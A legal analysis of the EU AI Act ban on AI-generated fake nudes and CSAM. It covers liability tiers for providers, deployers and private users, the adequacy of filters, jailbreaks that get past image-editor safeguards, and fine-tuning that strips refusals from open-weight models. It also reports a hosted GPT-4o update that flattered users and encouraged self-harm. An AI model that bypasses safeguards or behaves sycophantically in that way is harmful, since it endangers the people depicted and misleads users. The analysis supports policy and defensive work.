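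Even so, some limit is necessary, because another safeguard can nearly always prevent a few more harms. If dignity outweighed any cost, the law would require providers to withdraw every capable image generator. The requirement that safeguards be reasonable implies that lawmakers did not want this. A sensible compromise is to use the formula as a minimum. A provider should always take precautions that are worth their cost, and sometimes must take others because they have become state of the art or the harm is especially serious.

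The example also leaves out lawful requests that the filter blocks by mistake. Suppose the editor receives 10 million lawful requests a year and the filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand. It would block 10,000 lawful requests as well as the 900 prohibited ones, so about 11 out of 12 blocked requests would be lawful. Even a filter that rarely blocks lawful requests can block more of them than prohibited ones, because lawful requests are so much more common.

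The filter would still be worthwhile in this example. Its net benefit before counting wrongly blocked requests is €7 million, so each of those requests would have to cost €700 to cancel it. For most users, a wrong refusal is an annoyance that costs them far less than that. But if the filter wrongly blocked one request in a hundred, a cost of €70 each would cancel the benefit.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. Filters that react to bare skin will probably cause more trouble for doctors, artists and sex educators than for people retouching pictures of furniture. Seck and Maier warned that restrictions on technical capabilities could affect lawful content. They also noted that checking consent may require people to prove their identity, which creates particular privacy risks for sex workers.

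Providers have a financial reason to block too much. An inadequate filter can lead to a heavy fine, while the ban doesn't penalize refusing a lawful request. Regulators could reduce this imbalance by asking for both the share of prohibited requests allowed and the share of lawful requests refused, so that a provider can't improve one by making the other much worse. Providers could also let users appeal refusals, though a human reviewer would sometimes have to look at very private pictures.

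### A pass mark, a standard or case-by-case judgement

The law could instead set a fixed pass mark for safeguards. For example, a regulator might try 10,000 jailbreak prompts and allow at most 50 to succeed. Providers would know what they had to achieve, and the regulator would have less work to do. But the result would depend on which prompts the regulator chose. If it published them, providers could train their filters on those prompts without improving much against others. If it kept them secret, providers would lose some of that certainty. A provider that passed would also have little reason to improve its safeguards, even if much better filters became available.

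A technical standard would describe how to design, test and repair safeguards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard can receive a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it complies with the law. This presumption covers requirements on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so lawmakers would probably have to extend it to the ban. A standard would help small firms that can't afford to develop their own procedures. It could also require steps that a pass mark doesn't cover, such as a new test before each major update.

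Standards take years to write. Recital 2 attributes part of the burden of complying with the high-risk rules to late standards, and lawmakers have postponed most of those rules until December 2027 or August 2028. Jailbreaks change much faster, so a standard for safeguards would have to focus on procedures, because a list of approved filters would soon be out of date.

The present law relies on case-by-case judgement, so an authority can treat a small medical program differently from a photo editor with millions of anonymous users. This approach also makes outcomes hard to predict. Authorities in different countries might reach different decisions about similar editors, and a company could face a very large fine for misjudging what "adequate" means.

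The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are meant to help with this problem, but it can still change them after the consultation. It has already treated safeguards as important in other guidance. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft guidelines on high-risk systems exclude general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections, such as a chatbot that clearly declines. Refusal may be enough there, but an image editor that refuses one request and carries out the next is not reliable.

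Combining a fixed rule with case-by-case judgment would probably work best. Regulators could set a strict minimum for plain requests, which are easy to test and which any user might make. They could judge resistance to jailbreaks by the provider's test results, how quickly it corrects faults and the safeguards that comparable companies use. A standard could later set out the testing procedure. This would give providers a clear first target without implying that meeting it is enough.

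### The two image editors

The provider of the unfiltered image editor breaches the second tier. The editor makes people in photographs appear naked in response to plain requests and has nothing to prevent this, although working filters are available and competitors use them. The provider's lawful purpose and innocent advertising protect it only under the first tier. The provider might argue that filters are too expensive for a small company, but it could stop offering edits to photographs of people instead.

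Article 5(1a) requires prevention as well as correction, so a complaints form would not make the editor lawful, even if the provider answered every complaint within an hour. Adding a ban on fake nudes to the terms of use would not make it lawful either. When the legal ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, similarly said that removing content after the harm is done was "not nearly enough".

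The filtered image editor is probably lawful because its provider checks requests, pictures and accounts. A new jailbreak turns up every few weeks, but that does not by itself show that these safeguards are inadequate, since even good filters have weaknesses.

How quickly a provider fixes jailbreaks matters a great deal. If a new jailbreak appears every four weeks and the provider fixes it in two days, the editor is open to a known attack about 7% of the time. If each fix takes three weeks, the figure is 75%, and a person who wants a fake nude can usually make one by looking up the current jailbreak on a forum. The second provider would struggle to show that its safeguards are reliable.

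Other facts could change the result. The provider's case would be weaker if most of the jailbreaks were small variations on one another, because this would suggest that it was blocking particular phrases without fixing the underlying fault. Its case would also be weaker if the word "artistic" was enough for a jailbreak, or if the provider delayed a repair until after the holiday season to avoid losing sales. If it had tested the editor thoroughly, fixed whole groups of related jailbreaks and switched off the affected function in the meantime, an authority should find it compliant even though a few prohibited pictures got through.

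## Deployers and private users who misuse a system

The third tier of the EU ban applies to organisations that use an AI system and to individuals who use one in their work. According to the text Jarovsky quotes, they break the ban only if they use the system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". The quality of the system's safeguards makes no difference. An advertising agency that retouches holiday photographs with the unfiltered image editor complies with the ban, even though the editor's provider does not.

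Purpose depends on how the provider builds and sells the system in the first tier, but on what the deployer was trying to do on a particular occasion in the third, so a company could use the same photo editor lawfully 10,000 times and illegally once.

### The four situations in Recital 12

Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes three ways to break this rule and one situation the rule does not cover. A gossip website, for example, might want a fake nude of an actress.

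The website could ask a system without adequate safeguards, such as the unfiltered editor, for the image. It could use a jailbreak to get past the filtered editor's checks. Or it could upload her photograph to a lawful medical program that shows patients how they might look after breast surgery. In all three cases the website breaks the ban, and it can't defend itself by arguing that the provider should have stopped it.

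The fourth situation is an accident. The website's staff ask an AI image editor to remove the actress's coat, and it removes her dress as well. They wanted a picture of her in the dress, so they have not broken the ban. If they saw the result and ran the same request again, they would struggle to call the second picture an accident. Publishing the first picture could break other laws, even though nobody meant to make it.

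An authority would usually have to infer a deployer's purpose from the record of what the deployer did. Forty prompts that become steadily more explicit are strong evidence of a prohibited purpose, while entering one ambiguous prompt and then deleting the picture suggests an accident.

Knowing about a risk is probably not enough to put a deployer in the third tier. Suppose a clothing retailer edits 50,000 photographs of its models with an AI tool that it knows wrongly undresses about one person in a thousand. The retailer can expect about 50 nude pictures, although it wants none of them. "Purpose" normally means what someone is trying to achieve, even though many criminal laws treat a practically certain result as intended. The retailer would therefore probably stay outside the third tier, though it might be liable for the pictures under data protection law.

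The wording is less clear about failed attempts. If the filtered editor refuses the gossip website's request, the website has a prohibited purpose but gets no picture. The ban refers to a system that "generates or manipulates" prohibited material, which could describe what the system can do or what it did. Either way, a record of refused requests would be useful evidence if a later request succeeded.

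A deployer may also wrongly believe that it has consent. If a model's agent forges her signature on a consent form and a magazine relies on the form to make a nude picture of her, the magazine can argue that it never meant to make non-consensual material. That argument would be much weaker if the magazine had not asked for consent, because the law requires explicit consent.

The 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which predate the ban, state that deployers are expected not to bypass a provider's safeguards. Under the third tier, however, bypassing a safeguard is illegal only if the purpose is prohibited. A health publisher that jailbreaks a system to get a diagram of a breast examination does not violate the ban, though it may breach the provider's terms of use.

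### Whether the ban covers private individuals

People often assume that the ban on using AI to make intimate material of others without their consent applies to everyone. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that private individuals may no longer use AI to make such material, even on a home computer.

Article 3(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes from the definition of a deployer anyone who uses a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) also exempts such users from deployers' obligations. This suggests that a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home, for himself, is not a deployer and does not have a deployer's obligations.

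The exclusion does not cover people who make money from fake nudes, because the Commission considers an activity professional if it regularly brings someone an economic benefit. A person who takes paid orders for fake nudes in a chat group is therefore a deployer. The fine might be small, because the lower cap for small businesses would probably apply. The exclusion also does not protect providers, so an app for private customers has to comply with the first and second tiers like any other.

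A passage in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also supports Alexandersson. The Commission considers that criminal activities are never purely personal, even if nobody gains financially. On that view, the man who makes a fake nude from a photograph of his neighbour would be a deployer wherever his conduct is a crime.

The Court of Justice has interpreted a similar exclusion narrowly, the exemption for purely personal activities in data protection law. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a Swedish church volunteer who had published information about her colleagues on a website could not rely on the exemption, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. That reasoning would apply more readily to someone who makes a fake nude to post online than to someone who keeps it private.

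But Article 3(4) contains no exception for crimes, and the guidelines are not binding. The Commission's view would also make the scope of an EU ban depend on national criminal law. Two people who made and kept the same picture could be treated differently under the ban because only one lived in a country that punishes this. The better reading is probably that private users are outside the ban, at least if they keep what they make. The Commission could still settle this in the final version of its guidelines on the new bans.

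The dispute may matter little in practice. Alexandersson accepts that national criminal law will usually deal with private users, and the police are better placed than a market regulator to search someone's home computer.

### The criminal law on private users

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise several kinds of online abuse. The offences in Article 5, as set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)105*, include intentionally making sexual or intimate images of a person public online without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. They also include making or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activity and then making it public, again where serious harm is likely.

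These conditions exclude a lot of conduct. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it commits neither offence, and sending it to one friend may not count as making it public. A fake nude that shows no sexual activity is also a difficult case, because the offence for fakes mentions only sexual activity, while the other offence mentions intimate parts but seems to have been written for genuine images. The serious harm requirement should be easy to meet if a whole school has seen the picture, but harder if it was online for an hour and hardly anyone saw it.

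A directive does not make anyone guilty of a crime until national law puts it into effect. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to do this, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. They may go further than the directive, for example by punishing people who make a fake even if it is never published. Existing offences may apply in the meantime, and Alexandersson mentions unlawful breach of privacy and defamation in Sweden.

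The rules on CSAM are stricter. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish production with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Possession is also a crime, and prosecutors don't have to prove publication or serious harm. Member states may make one exception, for someone who makes realistic but artificial images and keeps them solely for private use, provided that no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk of their spreading. AI makes this exception hard to apply, because a user may not know whether a model's training data included abuse images.

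Both directives can apply to a fake sexual image of a real 16-year-old. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the directives interact. The choice of charge can matter because the 2024 offences depend on a lack of consent, so a defendant could claim that the teenager had agreed. Consent is normally no defence to a charge of making CSAM.

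England and Wales have gone further than the EU on fake images of adults. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it a crime to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they consent. Asking someone else to make one is also a crime. The prosecution does not have to show that the defendant shared the image or wanted to cause distress. The man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour and keeps it would commit an offence there, although he would probably be outside both the EU ban and the 2024 directive. Making fake indecent photographs of children was already illegal.

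### Businesses that build on another company's model

A business's role depends on what it does with the system, so it can move from the third tier to the first two without training a model of its own.

| What the business does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Uses another company's photo editor for its own advertising | Deployer |
| Builds an editor on another company's model for its own staff | Provider and deployer |
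| Builds an editor on another company's model and offers it to customers under its own name | Provider |
| Resells another company's editor under that company's name | Distributor |

A wedding photographer who retouches pictures with an AI system is a deployer. If she builds a website on the same model, puts her studio's name on it and lets couples upload their own photographs, she becomes a provider. She then also needs adequate safeguards against misuse by her customers, whereas as a deployer she only needed to have no prohibited purpose herself. Making the website free would not change this if it was part of her business.

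It is less clear whether a firm that rebrands an existing system becomes its provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who puts their own name on an existing high-risk system is treated as its provider. An ordinary photo editor is not normally high-risk, so the general definition applies, and a provider must have developed the system or had it developed. A firm that adds its own interface, instructions and filters to a model clearly meets that definition, but one that only replaces the logo on a finished editor could deny that it does. An authority might answer that the firm had ordered its own version.

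A distributor is in a different position because "placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, which someone who resells it later does not do.

If a customer uses the photographer's website to make a fake nude, the prohibited purpose is the customer's, not hers, so her liability depends on the second tier. She can't escape it by arguing that the model's developer should have trained the model to refuse, because the legal test applies to the system she offers. But the developer may be better able to fix some weaknesses, and the European Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take. The photographer can see her customers' accounts and close them, while a developer that hosts the model can block a jailbreak for every business that uses it.

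That division works only if the companies tell each other what they know. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, widen the existing information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers. An agent that edits a customer's whole photo collection could produce prohibited pictures that none of these companies had seen.

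The 2025 guidelines treat the company as the deployer if its staff act within its procedures and under its control. If the head of the gossip website orders a fake nude, the website breaks the ban. The junior employee who types the prompt is not a separate deployer, but may still have committed a crime. The website also remains the deployer if it hires a contractor to make the picture.

An employee might instead use the company's account to make a fake nude image from a colleague's photograph without anyone's knowledge. The company had no such purpose, and the employee was acting for personal reasons, so the third tier may apply to neither of them. Criminal law may still apply to the employee. The company would be in a worse position if a manager found out and let the use continue, because an authority could argue that the company had accepted it as its own.

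### When the provider is liable too

In the first of two examples, the gossip website uploads a photograph of the actress to the unfiltered editor, asks in plain words for a nude image of her and publishes the result. The website is liable under the third tier because it intended to make the image. The editor's provider is liable under the second tier because the output was foreseeable and nothing prevented it. Neither can use the other's breach as a defence.

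If the provider is a small company with a turnover of €8 million, its maximum fine is €560,000. If the website belongs to a media group with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. The actress may also be able to claim compensation from either of them.

In the second example, the website's operator uses the filtered editor, which refuses the operator's requests. The operator hires a specialist, who spends three weeks finding a complicated jailbreak that nobody has used before. The next day, the provider detects the unusual requests through its monitoring, closes the account, fixes the weakness and checks for similar ones. The operator is still liable, but the provider probably isn't, because it had good safeguards and responded quickly to the misuse.

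### Whether pursuing anonymous users is hopeless

Critics of focusing liability on users point out that many users are anonymous. A person can open an account under a false name, hide their location and use a service based in another country. The victim of a generated picture may have no idea who made it.

Police have nevertheless caught people who made such material. In February 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that an operation across 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. The operation began with a Danish man who had run a website where people paid to see AI-generated abuse images of children. In October 2024, an English court sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. He had sold such images in online chatrooms, and police caught him after he dealt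 with an undercover officer.

Both men sold or shared their images, which gave investigators payments and messages to follow. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and shows nobody the pictures leaves far fewer traces. Both cases also involved children, and police may put less effort into tracing fake nudes of adults.

People who make fake nudes of someone they know can be easier to find. In the Spanish case from 2023, investigators identified 11 boys. The original photograph can be a clue if few people had access to it. Hosted services may also have payment details and records of prompts. Many people who misused Grok made their requests in public.

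Authorities can reduce the harm without finding every user. Fontana and colleagues found that 170 repeat requesters accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases on Grok, so stopping those accounts could have prevented many pictures. X could have closed the accounts without knowing anyone's real name, and much faster than a court could have convicted their owners.

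## Open-weight models and the people who alter them

The provider of the filtered image editor can fix a jailbreak within days because it runs the model on its own servers, but the developer of the open-weight image model has to rely mainly on safeguards it built in before publishing the weights.

### What a developer gives up on release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped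 offering the file.

An improved version of an open-weight model helps only if people choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. Someone who uses a model to make fake nudes has no reason to install it.

The table shows what happens to common safeguards when a developer publishes the weights.

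| Safeguard | After release |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Still has an effect, but others can train the model on the missing material |
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Prompt and output filters | Users can leave them out |
| Watermarks that a service adds | Users can leave them out |
| Terms of use | Still apply, but the developer rarely learns of a breach |
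| Abuse detection | The developer can't see requests or close accounts |
| Reports of misuse | The developer can improve later versions but not existing copies |

Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens its refusals, so a business could publish a less safe version without knowing it.

The largest open-weight language models need expensive hardware, which limits who can alter them. Many image models run on home computers, so hardware is less of a barrier to altering them.

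### Safeguards inside the weights

Since users can discard filters, researchers are trying to build safeguards into the model. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so thoroughly that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which is harder than restoring an ability that a developer has suppressed.

In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and other researchers tested this approach on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered out text related to biological weapons, trained the models from scratch and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of such text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Filtering did not noticeably worsen the models' other abilities, but it did not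 stop them from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents. Another team found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole area of science or engineering, and works poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

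The ability to undress people in images is probably closer to the simple tendencies. Helping with biological weapons requires a large body of connected knowledge, while an add-on for fake nudes only has to teach an image model what certain body parts look like, and examples are easy to find. The Creţu team's experiment with children wearing glasses suggests that image models can also recombine what remains after filtering. The results for biology therefore don't show that an image model would resist an undressing add-on. Filtering could still stop the unaltered model from producing fake nudes in response to the plain requests most users would try first.

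Another approach is to simulate the attack during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how quickly the harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original weights to slow its return. A 2024 paper on one such method for language models reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Other researchers soon found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them.

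Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering expensive. But only one person may have to pay. Suppose better safeguards raise the cost of making an undressing add-on from €10 to €5,000. Few people would pay that for their own use, but if one person does and 20,000 others download the result, the cost is 25 cents per user. Safeguards in the weights therefore work best if websites also remove the add-ons that people manage to make.

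A developer can take other precautions before publishing the weights. It can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure how much effort this takes. It can also offer the model on its own servers for a few months and see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish.

### When weights become an AI system

The EU ban applies only to AI systems, so it covers published weights only if they count as a system. Article 2 of the AI Act, in the version that Osborne Clarke reproduces, lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that basis, a developer who publishes only weights does not supply an AI system, and the ban does not apply to the release, whatever the model can do.

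Few releases are that bare. A developer often adds an online demonstration, which is clearly a system, or a short program that takes a prompt and returns a picture. The program is harder to classify because a programmer can use it with a single command, while most other people would want buttons and a text box. A court could reasonably call it a system because the user doesn't have to add anything to get a picture.

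Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation mentions "open-source releases" as a way of distributing an AI system, but it is unclear whether releasing weights alone would fall under the ban. The phrase could include open weights, or it could refer only to complete programs, such as a photo editor whose code is public.

The strict reading is probably the better one for bare weights, even though it would let a developer avoid the ban by leaving out a few lines of code that volunteers would write within a day. The Act treats models and systems separately throughout, lawmakers could have added the word "model" to the ban, and a rule with such large fines should not depend on stretching a definition.

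The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only partly fill this gap. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A large image model can therefore qualify, and its developer must then have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers.

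### The open-source exemption

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the AI Act. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, systems prohibited under Article 5, or systems with transparency duties under Article 50. Publishing the code of an undressing program therefore does not make the program lawful. The authority applies the ban's three tiers in the usual way, whatever the licence. Product liability law has a separate open-source exemption with different conditions.

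A free release may also escape the ban because a system is placed on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. A company that gives away an image program to attract customers for its paid service is probably acting commercially, while a student who posts one for fun probably isn't. The ban also covers supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, but someone who downloads it for private use is not a deployer.

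When an open release does fall under the ban, what counts as a reasonable correction under Recital 12 depends partly on how the provider distributed the system. The provider of an open image program could publish a repaired version, stop offering the faulty one, warn businesses known to use it and ask websites to remove copies. It could not reasonably be expected to delete the program from users' computers.

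The recital makes this allowance for correction but not for prevention. That is sensible, because a developer who can't repair a system after release has more reason to make it safe beforehand. If the allowance also covered prevention, a company could reduce its duties by choosing the form of release that gave it the least control.

### From the developer to the home user

Suppose a company releases an open-weight image model together with a program that runs it. A stranger trains an add-on that lets the model undress people in photos, and a model-sharing site hosts the add-on. A man downloads all three and makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home.

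The company is not in the first tier, because it supplies the model for general use and its licence forbids illegal use. In the second tier, much depends on what the program does without the add-on. If it undresses people in response to a plain request, the stranger's contribution is irrelevant and the company needs adequate safeguards. A filter included with the program may not be enough, since anyone who runs the program can remove it, perhaps by deleting one line of code.

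If the program can make fake nudes only with the add-on, the company has a much better defence. The output must result from the system itself, and here the ability comes from the add-on's training rather than the company's. That requirement would still apply if an authority argued, as it might, that installing a ready-made add-on takes too little effort to be a "significant technical modification". The defence would be weaker if the program could already make unconvincing fake nudes and the add-on only made them more realistic.

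The company might also argue that it released the program years before the ban, but this may not help if the program is still available. According to Recital 39, high-risk systems have a grace period during which a provider can keep supplying new units of a type already on the market. This would be unnecessary if only the first release counted, and the ban has no grace period. New downloads since 2 December may therefore count as supply, though lawmakers may not have been thinking of downloads when they wrote about units.

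The stranger clearly intends the add-on for undressing people, but it is hard to call a file that does nothing on its own an AI system. The stranger's legal position depends on what else they publish.

| What the stranger publishes | AI system? | Position under the EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Only the add-on file | Probably not | Probably outside it |
| The add-on and a program that runs it, free and as a hobby | Yes | Probably outside it, because there is no commercial activity |
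| A website that runs the add-on for paying visitors | Yes | First tier |

The UK offence in section 99 avoids the first problem because it covers any "thing" made or adapted for generating intimate images, including a file.

Add-ons are a significant problem. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating real people, many of which were add-ons. Most of the models were on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. Not all the models were for making sexual images, but many had descriptions or tags suggesting that use.

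The model-sharing site normally has no duties under the EU ban for files that others provide. The ban probably doesn't cover the man at home either, because he is a private user, although his country's criminal law may apply. If the company had published only the weights and the stranger only the add-on, perhaps nobody in the chain would have broken the ban, even though the result was a fake nude of a real woman.

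### When altering a model makes someone its provider

A business that builds a product on someone else's model becomes the product's provider under the ban, however little it alters the model. Someone who combines the undressing add-on with the open-weight image model and sells the result as an app is the app's provider, even if the training took ten minutes.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 sets out when a person who changes a system replaces the original provider. The original provider must then give the new one information and technical help, unless it had made clear that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The ban has no equivalent rule. The original provider remains responsible for the version it supplied, but it is not the provider of a version someone else altered, because it did not supply that version.

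A separate test determines when someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold for the computing power used in the alteration, at one third of the amount used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is normally a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A modifier above the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

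If the original developer used 3 × 10²³ operations, the threshold is 10²³. A home graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 32 years to reach it, so the add-on's creator is far below the threshold for becoming a model provider. The threshold works reasonably well for documentation, because small changes need less of it. But it does not measure danger, since a very small add-on can completely change what an image model is used for. It also does not determine whether someone is the provider of an app under the ban.

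### The study of Hugging Face

Sites that host models also run some of them. As of July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without installing anything. A Space with an image editor is an AI system, so the doubts about bare weights don't apply to it.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) is the full AI Forensics study that includes the test of nine image editors described earlier. On 25 June, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. They used a language model to look for safeguards in the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had any check on the finished output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. The language model may have made mistakes, and reading the code could miss a filter that ran on another company's server.

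The researchers tested nine editors on an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven undressed her. The editors were the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. Because the researchers did not test the complete Spaces, a filter in a Space might have blocked some of the pictures, though hardly any Spaces in the wider sample had one.

Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people would ask for. Visitors received an error message instead of a picture. In one week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% of them were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 requests concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person such as a celebrity.

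Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum, because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. It may still overstate the share of visitors with sexual aims, since someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and the researchers kept no information that would let them count individuals. They also could not tell how many of the women in the uploaded pictures were real. Still, the figures are strong evidence that anyone who puts an unfiltered image editor on Hugging Face should foresee that people will use it for fake nudes.

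### What a host can do

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. In response to the study, the company reportedly told WIRED that there was a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and that it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan cited this response in a letter to the company, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), and asked it to explain the technical obstacles and say how many tools it had removed. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

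AI Forensics responded with a prototype that tests whether image-editing Spaces can undress people. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) reports that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used Gradio, a toolkit that usually lets other programs send requests to an app. A host can therefore automatically send each Space a test photograph, then check whether the result shows nudity and still has the same face. The researchers ran the prototype and found several Spaces that could undress people.

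The prototype has weaknesses. Someone has to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and the test misses sexualised pictures without nudity and systems that make fake nudes of celebrities from a name alone. The prototype doesn't refute Hugging Face's claim, because testing a tool occasionally is different from scanning every picture users make. But it makes the claim less important, because a host that finds a dangerous Space can remove it, or require its author to add a filter, without examining everyone's pictures.

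The AI Act probably doesn't make Hugging Face the provider of other people's Spaces, even when they run on its computers, because it neither developed them nor offers them under its own name. The Digital Services Act is more relevant. It gives hosts no general duty to monitor what users upload, and a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. But a host can lose this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. A report that names a particular undressing Space could give Hugging Face that knowledge, while a statistic about Spaces in general probably would not.

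An add-on file is a harder case because, if publishing it breaks no law, it is not illegal content and the Digital Services Act does not require the host to remove it. The gap in the ban therefore also weakens the rules for hosts, unless national law forbids the file.

Removing a model from one site may not achieve much by itself. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A single site can also enforce its rules unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed an altered language model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones online. Removing add-ons from large sites still makes them harder for casual users to find.

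### Whether to protect the original developer

The case for protecting developers starts with their limited control over what others do with their models. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch argued that people who defeat adequate safeguards should be responsible for the result. Their argument seems even stronger when an outsider trains an add-on, because the developer cannot detect or stop it. A developer liable for every later alteration could comply only by not publishing a capable image model.

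Critics can point out that the developer chose to give up control. A company that knows it can't recall a model should take more care before releasing it, by cleaning the training data and testing the model. But the choice to release it doesn't justify making the developer responsible for whatever strangers add afterwards.

Research also benefits from open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers can examine how a model works internally, check the developer's claims and repeat its experiments, which they often can't do with a model on a company's server. A developer could keep some of these benefits by giving weights only to approved researchers, but it would then be choosing its own examiners, and researchers at poorer institutions might not get access.

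Heavy liability might also reduce competition by leaving the market to a few large firms with hosted services. Small companies can build products on an open model without paying to train their own, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' pictures to another company. But cheaper products for businesses don't compensate the women in fake nudes. The best answer to both concerns is to require precautions that developers can afford. Data filtering was cheap in O'Brien's experiment, although filtering billions of pictures could cost more and, as Creţu's team found, make a model worse at lawful subjects.

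The main practical argument against protecting the original developer is that it may be the only party in the chain an authority can find. But that does not put the developer at fault, and a fine would not remove the copies.

A more convincing objection is that full protection would reward carelessness, because a company could skip every precaution, publish the weights and blame the users. AI Forensics' researchers had not altered the seven models that complied in their test, so the models' developers could not have blamed a later add-on for those results.

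The fairest rule would probably protect developers from liability for abilities that others add, but not for abilities the model had at release. To qualify for this protection, a developer should have cleaned the training data where practical, tested the model against plain requests and fine-tuning, and stopped offering any version with a serious known fault. The developer of the open-weight image model has made a good start by removing much of the sexual material from its training data. Its licence adds little, because people who want to make fake nudes will ignore it. If tests before release showed that the unaltered model almost never undressed people, the stranger who made the add-on should be responsible for it. Without such tests, the developer would have little basis for saying that the add-on supplied the ability, since researchers got explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 despite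 similar filtering.

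## Research, safety testing and models never meant for the public

The obvious way to test whether an image generator can make CSAM is to ask it for some, but in many countries a tester who succeeds has committed a crime. Even a failed attempt may be illegal, because several jurisdictions, including the United States, prohibit trying to generate CSAM for any purpose, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). Yet under the EU ban, providers are expected to show that their safeguards work.

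Fake nudes of adults are easier to test for than CSAM, because a tester can use pictures of a consenting or invented adult. Neither option exists for CSAM, so most of testers' legal difficulties concern that material.

### The exclusions for research and for work before release

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, contains two relevant exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

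The research model falls under Article 2(6) because the university laboratory built it to study how image models combine concepts and only the laboratory's staff use it. Its lack of filters doesn't change that. But if the university also used the model to illustrate its brochures, research would no longer be the model's sole purpose.

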